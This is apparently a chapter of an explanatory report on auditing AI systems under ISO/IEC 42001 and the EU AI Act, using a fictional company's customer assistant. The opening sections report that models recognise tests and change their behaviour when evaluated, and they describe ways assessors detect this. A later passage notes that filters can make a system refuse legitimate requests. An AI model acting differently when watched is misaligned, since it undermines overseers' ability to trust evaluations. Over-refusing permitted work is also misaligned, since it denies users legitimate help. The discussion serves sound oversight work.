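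Anthropic's own measurements suggest that recognising a test influences its models fairly often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator using tools that read the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge model then scored each one. In 43% of them, awareness of the test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post discussing these figures, criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of the effect's direction or size. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 is safer or less safe than its test results suggest.

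An assessor has to measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour for the particular model and task, because the evidence doesn't support a general correction, such as doubling every measured rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

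#### What an assessor can do

The simplest check is to run part of the test twice, with and without a line telling the model that it is being tested. A large difference in results suggests that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Finding no difference does not rule this out, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

More realistic tests help too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that places a new model in recent real conversations and measures how it responds. The share of these simulations that models judged to be tests was much closer to the share for real traffic than the share for traditional tests was. The method also gave useful estimates of misbehaviour after release, though simulating the tools that an agent uses remains difficult. OpenAI notes that developers usually can't share private conversations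 with outside evaluators, but it found that public collections of conversations can still give informative results. Norvale's auditors are better placed than most because they have the company's permission to use real customer questions.

An assessor with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that the model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning would not be enough. Researchers have trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with users. An assessor could use the same technique to estimate what the result would have been if a model had not recognised the test, but would need the kind of access that Annex VII allows only as a last resort.

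Evaluators are sometimes right to give no result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested. This left the public without an independent judgement, but a favourable report based on unreliable tests would have been worse.

Developers no longer rely on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes combining tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditing in which people search for bad behaviour. An assessor can ask for the monitoring results and compare them with the test results. Norvale's equivalent of monitoring results is its complaints file. If the assistant gives harmful answers to about 1.2% of questions, the file should contain some complaints about them, though many customers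 who get a bad answer will never report it.

### Results that expire

Norvale's customers may have a newer version of the assistant by the time the auditors finish their calculations. A company that releases a model once a year has less of a problem, but it may still change the prompt, filters and tools around the model every week.

Norvale could automatically run a short set of questions after each update, since repeating the full suite every time would be impractical. It could run the full suite when a result changes or when the update affects a serious risk. The short set should include new questions from time to time, or engineers will gradually tune the assistant to it.

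Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment. The provider therefore decides first which changes to report, and a company that defines "update" as Norvale does might never report a new system prompt.

The auditors attach the model, prompt and filter identifiers to their result, along with the start and end times of the run. If an editor publishes new wording tomorrow, the 12 answers will no longer measure what customers are getting, but they will still be evidence about the version that Norvale released untested last Tuesday.

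## Recording and grading non-conformities

By the end of stage 2, Norvale's auditors have an engineer's statement, some missing sign-offs, a procedure with an undefined word and 12 harmful answers. None of these is a finding yet, because ISO 19011 defines a finding as the result of evaluating the evidence against the criteria. The auditors now have to compare each item with a requirement and decide whether Norvale met it.

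### From evidence to finding

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's statement that prompt changes skip the suite | Where to look | Little, now that the records agree with it |
| Four of 59 sampled changes had no sign-off, and neither did the year's other 14 prompt changes | The safety lead approved none of the 18 prompt changes | Whether Norvale's procedure required approval |
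| The procedure never defines "update" | Staff can read the rule in two ways | Which reading Norvale needed |
| The risk assessment relies on the release procedure to control careless prompt changes | Norvale's own plan needed the wider reading | Whether the gap did any harm |
| 12 harmful answers to 1,000 questions | The version in use probably exceeds 0.5% on real questions | Whether a test before release would have caught this |

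The safety lead's claim that every update passes the suite still conflicts with the records, unless prompt changes don't count as updates. The auditors can't settle this by asking more people what "update" means, so they look at which changes Norvale needed the word to cover. If it excludes prompt changes, as the safety lead reads it, nothing controls a risk that Norvale identified and assigned to this procedure.

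The auditors then show Norvale a draft. *A guide to raising and documenting an ISO27001 non conformity* explains that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires auditors to discuss each non-conformity with the client, to make sure that the evidence is accurate and that the client understands it. If Norvale produced an email in which the safety lead approved one of the 18 changes the day before its release, the auditors would check the email and reduce the count to 17. If Norvale replied that most of the changes were small, the count would stay at 18, because that reply is about seriousness. The auditors then make the decision themselves, though Norvale can appeal.

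### Breaching the standard or the company's own rule

The requirement behind a non-conformity can come from the company's own documents, which The Auditor's *Writing Nonconformities* takes to include contracts and specifications. A company can therefore fail an audit for breaking a rule it adopted voluntarily.

A company that breaks its own rule also breaches the standard if that rule is how the company meets one of the standard's requirements. GHTF's *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012), guidance by a voluntary group of regulators and manufacturers, gives two examples from medical-device manufacturing. In the first, a manufacturer's procedure requires it to revalidate its injection moulding every year, and it misses a year. The device standard, ISO 13485, doesn't require annual revalidation, nothing about the process had changed, and safety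 doesn't seem to be affected. The auditor records only that the manufacturer didn't follow its own procedure. In the second, a manufacturer has chosen to validate its radiation sterilisation by a published method that requires a dose audit every quarter, and it skips the audits. It was free to choose another method, but without the audits it can't be sure that its products are sterile. The auditor records a breach of the standard's requirements for production.

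Norvale's case is closer to the sterilisation example. Clause 8.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to carry out the controls it has chosen for its AI risks. Norvale chose the release procedure as its control for careless prompt changes but didn't apply it to any of them, so it has breached the standard. The auditors should cite the standard first because "update" has no definition, and Norvale could therefore argue that it never broke its own procedure.

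The 12 harmful answers don't breach a requirement by themselves. The only limit is Norvale's own 0.5%, which applies to results from its suite, and Norvale never ran that suite on this version. The auditors therefore can't record that Norvale exceeded its limit, but they can use the 12 answers as evidence of how much the untested change may matter.

### Writing the record

A record has three parts: the requirement, a statement of how the organisation failed to meet it, and the evidence. Robitaille (2007), in *Painless Nonconformities*, gives the same three and advises auditors to leave out blame, root causes and solutions. Here is a bad record of what the auditors found:

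> The safety lead and the editors are careless about testing. A release engineer admitted that editors bypass the test suite because a full run takes four hours. Many updates have no sign-off, and the assistant is unsafe. Norvale should connect the editors' tool to the test suite.

Most of this record might be true, but it names no requirement, so Norvale could fairly ask what it had done wrong. "Many" could mean four or 200, "unsafe" is an opinion, and the record exposes the engineer.

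A better version would be:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | ISO/IEC 42001, clause 8.1: the organisation must implement the controls it has chosen for its AI risks. Norvale's risk assessment names the release procedure as the control for careless changes to the system prompt. That procedure requires a passed test suite and the safety lead's sign-off before release. |
| Failure | Norvale does not apply the release procedure to changes to the assistant's system prompt. |
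| Evidence | The servers' record lists 240 changes last year. In a random sample of 59, four had no sign-off dated before release, all of them prompt changes. A check of the remaining 14 prompt changes found no sign-offs. The list of test runs shows none for the prompt changes of last Tuesday and of May (complaint ticket attached). The procedure does not define "update". In the auditors' test of the version in use (identifiers attached), 12 of 1,000 answers were harmful, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 2.1%. |

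This version leaves out the engineer because the records are enough to prove the same thing. MDSAP is a programme in which several countries' regulators rely on a single audit of a device manufacturer. Under its *Guidelines on the use of Quality management system* (2021), auditors should identify the people who supplied the evidence by job title. This protects staff in a large factory, but in a two-person team a job title is enough to identify someone.

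The auditor records the missing definition as evidence but doesn't name it as the cause. It may well be the cause, but perhaps someone at Norvale decided years ago to exempt prompt changes and nobody wrote it down, or perhaps no one thought to revise the procedure when the editors' tool was introduced. Each of these would need a different fix, and Norvale is better placed to find out which is true. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars auditors from suggesting causes or solutions, since they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit.

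A record can leave out the cause and still help Norvale find it. MDSAP requires a record to help the manufacturer identify the cause, and precise evidence does that. GHTF gives an example of poor wording: "Document control was inadequate because of multiple occurrences of obsolete documents being utilized". Its improved version lists three obsolete procedures and where the auditor found each one, in the calibration, receiving and design departments. A manager who reads the list can go to those departments and ask how the old copies got there.

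GHTF advises combining repeated failures to meet the same requirement, unless they concern different aspects of it. All 18 changes at Norvale bypassed the same control, so the auditors should write one record. Separate records would make Norvale look chaotic and encourage 18 separate repairs.

The report should also include what went well. Every sampled change by the release team had a sign-off, and readers need to know that the procedure works there. The Government of Canada's *GD211 Training, Module 4*, which covers audit reports, warns that readers will assume any area the report doesn't mention wasn't audited.

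### Major or minor?

ISO/IEC 17021-1 grades non-conformities as major or minor. A major non-conformity "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results", and a minor one doesn't. Under a note to the definition, reproduced in the EU railway agency (ERA) glossary entry *Major nonconformity*, auditors could choose "major" when there is significant doubt that effective process control is in place or that products will meet specified requirements. They could also choose it when several minor non-conformities concern the same requirement or issue, since together these could demonstrate a systemic failure.

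Before granting a certificate, the certification body must verify that the client has fixed any major non-conformity. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan to fix it.

Norvale's managers would argue for a grade of "minor". The release team handled 222 of the year's 240 changes, or 92.5%, and all its sampled releases had a sign-off. Editors mostly correct wording. The assistant answers questions about parcels, and the auditors have found no customer who was seriously harmed. The 12 harmful answers came from a harder set of questions than Norvale's own suite, so they don't show that the assistant would have failed that suite. On this view, the management system works but has a gap in one definition, which Norvale could fix in an afternoon.

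The argument for "major" is based on prompt changes alone, and the control missed all 18 of them. No one forgot a step, because there was no step for prompt changes. Norvale had identified the risk and believed it had a control, but it had none. The expert's comparison of the old and new prompts also suggests that the missing control had consequences.

"Major" seems right. The note requires significant doubt, not proof of harm, and 18 unsigned changes and an estimated 1.2% of harmful answers are strong reasons to doubt that Norvale controls what it releases. "Minor" would be reasonable if the editors had run the suite every time and only failed to get the signature, or for a single missing sign-off among the release team's 222. DNV, a certification body with its own grading scheme, treats a single lapse in following a procedure as minor if it doesn't affect the product or service, and raises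 the grade if the problem persists.

### Why it can't be an opportunity for improvement

An opportunity for improvement is a suggestion about something that already meets the requirement. Suppose the auditors needed ten minutes to match each of Norvale's sign-offs to its test run because the two records shared no reference number. The records would be adequate but awkward to use, and the auditors could note this as an opportunity for improvement. Norvale would not have to act on it.

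Clients ask for the label because of that freedom. In *Nonconformity*, Lau describes managers asking for it at two audits a week apart. One thought that non-conformities made the company look bad. The other needed a certificate to bid for an important contract and feared that a non-conformity would prevent it. Lau refused both times and told the second manager that a non-conformity delays a certificate until the parties agree on a course of action, but doesn't rule it out. Lau also wonders, half joking, whether such refusals explain a recent drop in audit assignments. That possibility is a serious concern when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

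Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, non-conformities "shall not be recorded as opportunities for improvement". If Norvale's finding were recorded as a suggestion, the certification body would have no grounds for asking to see a fix, and whoever decided on the certificate would read a report in which every requirement appeared to be met.

Certification bodies have tried to add a category between the two. In European Accreditation's *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020), one of them asks the association of Europe's accreditation bodies whether it may record an "observation", meaning something that could later become a non-conformity. The association allows this if auditors can clearly tell observations from opportunities for improvement and the scheme doesn't forbid it. It is stricter about the body's definition of "major" as a finding with "crucial impact" on the system's objectives, because auditors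 must first establish that the client failed to meet a requirement and only then consider how much it matters. Some schemes avoid the problem. In the Canadian training material, for example, auditors are instructed to leave opportunities for improvement out of their reports.

### The dispute over "major"

The definition of a "major" non-conformity used to be much broader. Under the 2011 edition of the certification rules, failing to meet even one requirement of the standard counted as major. Under the 2015 edition, a non-conformity is major if it affects the intended results. Some accreditation bodies were unhappy with the change.

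European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* records an objection from RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, in March 2018. A company seeking an ISO 9001 quality-management certificate couldn't show that its management review covered two topics the standard requires. The certification body graded the non-conformity as minor because the company's quality department was dealing with both topics. The company added the topics to its review template, promised to use the template the following year and received its certificate. RvA accepted that the certification body had followed the definitions exactly, but objected that it had certified a company after an audit had shown that the company did not meet every requirement. RvA wanted any failure to meet a requirement of the standard to stay open until the client had shown that its fix worked.

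The reply defended the new rule. The standard was meant to have two types of non-conformity, one of which a certification body could close on the basis of a plan. Intended results differ between organisations, even those of similar size in the same business, so the same lapse may matter more in one than in another.

RvA has a point about what readers of a certificate assume. Accredia's *EN ISO/IEC 17021:2015*, a presentation by Italy's accreditation body, calls it a "paradox" that a company could be certified with a minor non-conformity still open. But RvA's rule would delay a certificate as long for a missing line in a template as for a year of untested releases, and would give auditors a strong reason not to record small failures. The weakness of the new definition is that it depends on results the client has partly defined for itself, so auditors have little to measure a failure against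 when a company's objectives are vague.

NQA's *Managing Non-Conformities*, a certification body's guide for its clients, still uses the old wording, which says that auditors issue majors when a client fails to fulfil one of the standard's requirements. Read literally, that would make Norvale's case a major whatever the denominator, and RvA's template case a major too. Anyone comparing the number of majors at two companies should first check that their certification bodies define "major" the same way.

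### Scoring instead of sorting

GHTF dropped "major" and "minor" because two grades gave regulators in different countries too little detail to share. Its system scores each non-conformity instead:

- 3 points if the failure is against a clause with a direct influence on the device's safety and performance, such as design or production, or 1 point if the influence is indirect, as with a quality policy
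- 1 more if either of the last two audits of the same sub-clause found a non-conformity there
- 1 more if the company has no documented procedure for the requirement
- 1 more if a non-conforming device reached the market

The total can reach 6, but auditors record that as 5, since a 5 already calls for intervention. Four of GHTF's examples, with Norvale added as if its assistant were a medical device, come out like this:

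| Non-conformity | Clause | Repeat | No procedure | Released | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record of one quarterly management review | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No quality policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier replaced without approval; earlier finding on the same sub-clause | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Device shipped without the design validation that the company's procedure requires | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
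| Norvale's untested prompt changes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Norvale gets 3 points because the failure concerns control over what it releases. It gets no point for a repeat failure, because this is its first audit. It also gets none for a missing procedure, because under MDSAP that point is not added when a procedure covers the topic incompletely. It gets 1 point for release, by analogy with the device shipped without validation. The grade is 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4. If next year's audit found the same failure, the grade would be 5.

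GHTF adds a point whenever a procedure is missing. MDSAP has also narrowed this rule, adding the point only if the company failed to do what the procedure should have covered. This seems fairer to a small company that does the work properly without writing it down.

Scores make an auditor's reasoning easier to check, since a reader can see which points make up a 4, but they still depend on judgement. The choice of clause can change the result by two points, and auditors can often write up the same facts under more than one clause. MDSAP therefore tells them to choose the requirement that gives the highest grade, and to prefer a requirement to do something over a requirement to document it. The scale also measures harm crudely. The unapproved supplier and the unvalidated device both score 4, although only the device reached customers, and shipping a flawed device adds one point whether the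 flaw is trivial or fatal.

MDSAP relates its scores to the older grades. Failures under the indirect clauses are generally comparable to minor non-conformities, and releasing a non-conforming device is comparable to a major one. By that comparison, Norvale's case is again a major non-conformity.

### CEDAR-42001: grading by rule

CEDAR-42001, a method by Surve and colleagues for assessing conformity to ISO/IEC 42001, breaks the standard's main clauses into 159 questions. For each one, the assessor records the evidence, how far the organisation meets the requirement and how serious a failure would be. A program then works through 26 rules in order of priority, and the first one that fits determines the result: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor non-conformity, major non-conformity or not assessed. The method treats a failure as more serious if it is systemic, could have a high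 physical impact or is critical to safety or security.

The assessor also rates how well developed each practice is, giving it five scores from 0 to 4. Three of these cover monitoring, improvement and coordination across the parts of the system. A conforming practice counts as high assurance if these three scores average at least 2.5. A practice that meets the standard but scores 3, 2 and 2 averages 2.33, so it does not count as high assurance.

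Surve and colleagues tested this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional maker of mobile robots, for which they wrote a full set of management-system documents. Meridian is strong on conventional safety, with an independent emergency-stop chain and validated stopping distances, but weak on AI. The company does not monitor how its models perform in service. The scope of its management system excludes the network that carries stop messages to the robots, and its statement of applicability lists controls as implemented without evidence that they operate.

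| Result for Meridian | Questions |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 143 |
| of which high assurance | 49 |
| Opportunity for improvement | 1 |
| Minor non-conformity | 8 |
| Major non-conformity | 7 |

Meridian conformed on 89.9% of the questions, but only 34.3% of those answers reached high assurance. The second figure depends on how the researchers defined high assurance. Raising the required average to 2.75 lowers it to 22.4%, and averaging all five scores instead of three raises it to 46.2%. It stays below half in all five versions they tried.

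The figures come from a company the researchers invented, so they aren't evidence of how common such gaps are in real companies. Meridian triggered only nine of the 26 rules. A single analyst wrote the 159 questions, and another analyst might have divided the standard differently.

The researchers also applied the method to the public record of the 2023 Cruise robotaxi accident. They could answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and they found non-conformities in 50 of those. This was to be expected, because accident reports describe what went wrong and seldom mention routine work done well. A grade alone gives a company little guidance. For example, Cruise's poor communication after the accident and the car's decision to pull over were both graded major, but the first requires changes to how managers disclose information and the second to control software.

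The program always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but assessors supply those inputs. At Norvale, an assessor who saw the failure as 18 changes out of 18 would mark it as systemic, while one who saw it as 18 out of 240 might not. The program would then give the same evidence two different grades. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether independent assessors would agree.

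### Would another assessor agree?

Simple percentages can make agreement between assessors look better than it is. Suppose two auditors grade the same 50 non-conformities separately:

| | Auditor B: major | Auditor B: minor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A: major | 4 | 4 |
| Auditor A: minor | 4 | 38 |

They agree on 42 of the 50, or 84%. But each calls 84% of the cases minor, so they would agree often even if they graded at random in those proportions. The expected agreement is 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. Cohen's kappa, the simpler relative of the weighted version used to compare language models with experts, corrects for this:

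κ = (0.84 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.4

That is closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). The table shows 12 cases that at least one auditor called major, and the auditors agreed on only four of them. When certification depends on the grade, the outcome could therefore depend on which auditor is assigned.

There is little published evidence on how well real assessors of AI systems would perform. For AIReg-Bench, people with legal training scored short pieces of documentation written for the benchmark, and they sometimes disagreed widely. Norvale's auditors also have to weigh interviews, logs and test results.

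#### Two reviews in New York

One disagreement over an AI rule concerns New York City's Local Law 144. The law requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025.

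The department examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results.

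The Comptroller called the 17 violations potential, so the city did not necessarily miss 16 of them. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to investigate all of them fully, though it may look at some. Until someone fully investigates them all, the true number could be anywhere from a handful to more than 17. All 32 companies had published a bias audit, so neither review provides much information about employers that published nothing.

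The gap probably comes more from method than from judgement. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both. An official who reads a bias audit without a list of questions may well check only that it exists and has the right headings, and not ask whether its author was independent of the tool's vendor.

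The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, strengthen its reviews and make more use of interviews, demonstrations and system documentation. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. A second comparison on the same 32 companies would show whether these changes have brought the department's findings closer to the Comptroller's.

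#### Getting closer to the same answer

A certification body can do something similar on a small scale by having several auditors grade the same written case separately, then discuss their differences before they meet a client. It can also require auditors to give a reason with every grade, such as "major, because no prompt change went through the control", so that a reviewer can check the grade against the records.

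Norvale's two auditors grade the finding separately before comparing notes. One grades it "major", while the other grades it "minor" because the release team has a good record. The second auditor concedes when the first points out that the release team never saw these changes. They record the finding as major and include that reason so that the certification body's reviewer can decide whether it justifies the grade.

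## Correcting non-conformities and deciding on the certificate

Norvale can't get its certificate while the major non-conformity is open. The certification body gives Norvale a fixed time to analyse the cause and describe its correction, which repairs the instance found, and its corrective action, which removes the cause so that the failure doesn't recur.

### Correction and the search for similar cases

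On the day of the closing meeting, an editor restores the system prompt from before last Tuesday, because it is the last version that the safety lead approved together with the current model. Over the next few days, testers run the suite on the four prompt changes in the auditors' sample, and the safety lead signs off each one. The safety lead dates each signature with the actual day of signing, because backdating would falsely show that the missing approvals had been given on time.

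Those four changes came up by chance, so Norvale tests the other 14 as well. Later edits have replaced some of the wording, but testing it can still show which customers' earlier answers Norvale should check. The complaint in May was about a promised refund that Norvale doesn't offer. Staff search the conversation logs for the same promise, find nine more customers who received it, and pay them.

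Norvale also looks for other ways the assistant's answers could change without being tested. The assistant quotes help articles from the shop's website, and complaint handlers edit those articles about 40 times a year without running the test suite. The auditors' sample could not have included these edits, because the servers' record lists only changes to the assistant itself.

### Finding the cause

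The editors' changes probably lacked sign-offs because the procedure never defined "update". An old copy shows that when Norvale wrote the procedure, engineers made every change to the assistant, and "update" meant whatever they released. The editors got their own tool a year later, but without a definition, nobody had to decide whether the procedure covered their changes. The managers first blamed the editors' carelessness, but carelessness would probably have affected the release team too, and every release sampled from that team had a sign-off.

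Norvale could keep asking why, such as why nobody reviewed the procedure when the new tool arrived. It can sensibly stop at a cause that it can remove and whose removal would have prevented the failure. The undefined term "update" meets both conditions, so Norvale now defines it as any change that can alter an answer, including changes to the model, system prompt, filters, tools and help articles.

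People can still forget a definition, so Norvale adds a release gate, a program that blocks any change unless that exact version has passed the test and been signed off. Editors avoided the test suite because it takes four hours, and if correcting a misleading sentence always took that long, somebody would look for a way round the gate. Editors can therefore restore the last approved version at once, while new wording waits for a test run that night.

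### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Norvale could have chosen something cheaper:

| Repair | Why it looks adequate | What would still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the 18 missing signatures | The records are complete | The next prompt change goes out untested |
| Retrain the editors | They had never heard that the tests applied | Their tool still publishes untested wording, and a new editor may miss the course |
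| Rewrite the procedure so that "update" excludes the prompt | The documents match the practice | Nothing controls careless prompt changes |
| Fix the 12 harmful answers | The assistant passes when the auditors repeat the same questions | Similar questions still get harmful answers |

A company can sometimes legitimately rewrite a procedure to match its practice. The device manufacturer that skipped an annual revalidation could reasonably drop the requirement if it recorded why safety didn't depend on it. But Norvale's risk assessment relies on the release procedure to control prompt changes. An auditor who receives a rewritten rule should ask which risk the old rule controlled and what controls that risk now.

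### Deadlines and the assessor's check

ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves most deadlines to the certification body. Schellman's *What to Do When You Have an ISO-Related Nonconformities* (2022), which the firm updated in March 2026, gives one set, counted from the close of the audit:

| Grade | Cause and plan | Evidence of correction | Evidence of corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
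| Minor | 14 days | 30 days | By the next review |

Schellman keeps a non-conformity open until it has accepted all three.

For major non-conformities, the standard adds a final deadline, which NABCB's checklist repeats. If the certification body can't verify the correction within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must carry out another stage 2 before recommending certification. Norvale would have made about 120 more updates by then, so much of the original evidence would be out of date.

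A short deadline speeds up the repair but leaves less evidence that it works. Norvale changes its prompt about 18 times a year, so auditors would have only about three changes to check after 60 days. Suppose its certification body allows more time. The gate goes live after a month, and the auditors return three months later. By then Norvale has made 70 changes under the new definition: 55 by the release team, five to the prompt and ten to help articles. The auditors check all 15 prompt and article changes and a random sample of 25 of the others. All 40 have a passed test and a sign-off dated before release.

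Fifteen changes without a failure are encouraging, but a process that still failed one time in ten would produce the same result about 21% of the time. The auditors therefore test the gate directly by asking an editor to publish an unsigned sentence, which the server blocks. An engineer with administrator rights can switch the gate off, which might be necessary in an emergency, but the server logs this and alerts the safety lead. The log shows that nobody has done it.

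The technical expert then repeats the safety test with 1,000 new questions, since Norvale has seen the old ones, and finds three harmful answers. If both versions had the same underlying rate, three or fewer of the 15 harmful answers from the two tests would fall in the second test about 2% of the time, so the assistant has probably improved. But under the auditors' pass rule this result is inconclusive, and the true rate could still be above 0.5%. The auditors report this but close the non-conformity, because it concerned changes that escaped the release procedure, and they have good evidence that the gate now stops them.

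### Who takes the decision

The auditors recommend a decision, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires other people to make it. Norvale's auditors spent months grading the finding, accepting the plan and checking the repair, so they may want the repair to succeed or be reluctant to admit that they missed something. A reviewer who has never met Norvale's staff is better placed to notice if the evidence doesn't support the recommendation. ISO/IEC 42006 requires reviewers to understand AI and auditing too, because otherwise they could do little more than check that the file was complete.

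Norvale's reviewer asks why the team accepted three harmful answers when that result was inconclusive under its own rule. The auditors explain that the non-conformity was about the release procedure. The reviewer records the question and answer and grants the certificate. If the reviewer had refused, Norvale could have appealed to people who had neither audited it nor made the decision.

This safeguard is limited because the reviewer depends on what the auditors wrote down and works for a body that the client pays. It is also weaker after certification. Following a surveillance audit, the certification body may maintain the certificate based only on the team leader's conclusion, unless the leader reports a major non-conformity or another possible reason for suspension. Other staff must monitor these reports, but an auditor who played down serious deviations, as TÜV's auditors did at PIP,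 might never trigger the independent review.

### Surveillance, suspension and withdrawal

During the certificate's three-year cycle, each surveillance audit must cover complaints, internal audits, any changes and the actions taken on earlier non-conformities. The report must also identify the current version of the statement of applicability, so a reader can see whether Norvale has dropped a control.

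At the first of these audits, the auditors would check that the gate was still on and that nobody had added another way around it. Because the audits are annual, about 18 prompt changes could go out before the next one if an engineer disabled the gate the day after the auditors left. Complaints may reveal a problem sooner. A customer can complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether Norvale's management system is working.

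The certification body must suspend a certificate if the system has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements, or if the client won't allow audits on schedule. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid and usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't fix the problem in the time allowed, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. Reducing the scope could remove a badly run product from a company's certificate while keeping a well-run one covered.

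Recertification examines the whole system again. The client must correct any major non-conformity and the certification body must verify the correction before the old certificate expires. If they miss that date, the certification body can restore the certificate within six months, once the outstanding work is finished. After that, the client needs at least another stage 2 audit.

Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can keep testing the AI system itself and decides which reported changes need a new assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 certification instead covers how a company manages changes, so Norvale's certificate remains valid through 240 updates a year.

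### When an update requires a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this means a change which the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and which either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The paper applies this definition to a retailer's tool for screening job applications:

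| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge promotions, adds staff data and analyses candidates' videos | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate this |
| The retailer extends it from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies | Unclear: the purpose is similar, but it affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear: accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
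| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Unclear: the risk may change although the code and data do not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, which changes accuracy significantly | It depends on whether the first assessment covered this |

A retailer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on these questions in June 2026.

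A new assessment may be less work than it sounds. The Commission's general guide to product rules says that nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect. For most high-risk uses, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so it decides whether its own change is substantial. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests recording the date, the person responsible and the justification for each relevant change, and asking whether it is substantial. An authority could later use these records to challenge the provider's judgement.

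#### Planning for change

Providers can avoid reassessments by planning for more changes in the first assessment. Schnurr calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. Writing only "we may replace the model" arguably covers every future model, but it leaves an assessor with nothing to assess. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a better approach. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), it can authorise a change plan together with a medical device. Later changes need no new submission if they follow the plan's method and meet its acceptance criteria. If a change fails the criteria, FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer record it but not implement it.

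Suppose Norvale adapts its assistant to screen job applicants. A useful plan might allow retraining every three months on the same kind of data, as long as accuracy for each demographic group stays within two percentage points of the figure measured in the assessment. The plan would not cover replacing the underlying model.

Systems that keep learning after release are harder to plan for. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. But *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Commission hasn't said whether drift counts as "foreseen" when the provider can predict the limits of the drift but not its course.

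#### Where to draw the line

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes treating any change to a system's configuration as a substantial modification. This rule would be easy to apply and would have prevented Norvale's argument about the word "update". But a product like Norvale's would need 240 reassessments a year, so the rule could work only if most of the reassessment were automatic. The paper also criticises the Act for setting no confidence level or expiry date for a claim of conformity. Adding these would help with fast-changing systems, although someone would still have to choose the figures.

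Defining a substantial change by the technique used would invite evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a company might adjust a model through prompts instead of retraining it so that it can argue the change was not substantial, even if the effect was the same. At Norvale, a shortened prompt was the main suspected cause of the extra harmful answers. A change's effect on the system's behaviour is therefore a better guide than the amount of engineering it took.

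Overall accuracy is too narrow a measure of behaviour, though. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it nightly for a month and adds new fairness constraints. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but the system's explanations become useless to clinicians. Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if there is no change in its function, the commitments that make it trustworthy or how well it meets those commitments. This test would catch the failed explanations. Taken literally, it would also make an improved system a new one, so it needs the same kind of exemption for planned changes.

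Even a sound rule for single systems can miss failures that arise when one system relies on another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's system for estimating surgical risk passes its scores to a second system, which uses them to set alarm thresholds after operations. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, but only if the first vendor tells it about the update.

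A corrective action can itself require reassessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes corrective actions and new risk controls among the changes that may matter for conformity. For example, a strict filter added to stop harmful answers may also make the system refuse more legitimate requests from one group of users. The check on a corrective action should therefore cover both whether it fixed the fault and what else it changed.

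### Frontier developers, where no certificate is at stake

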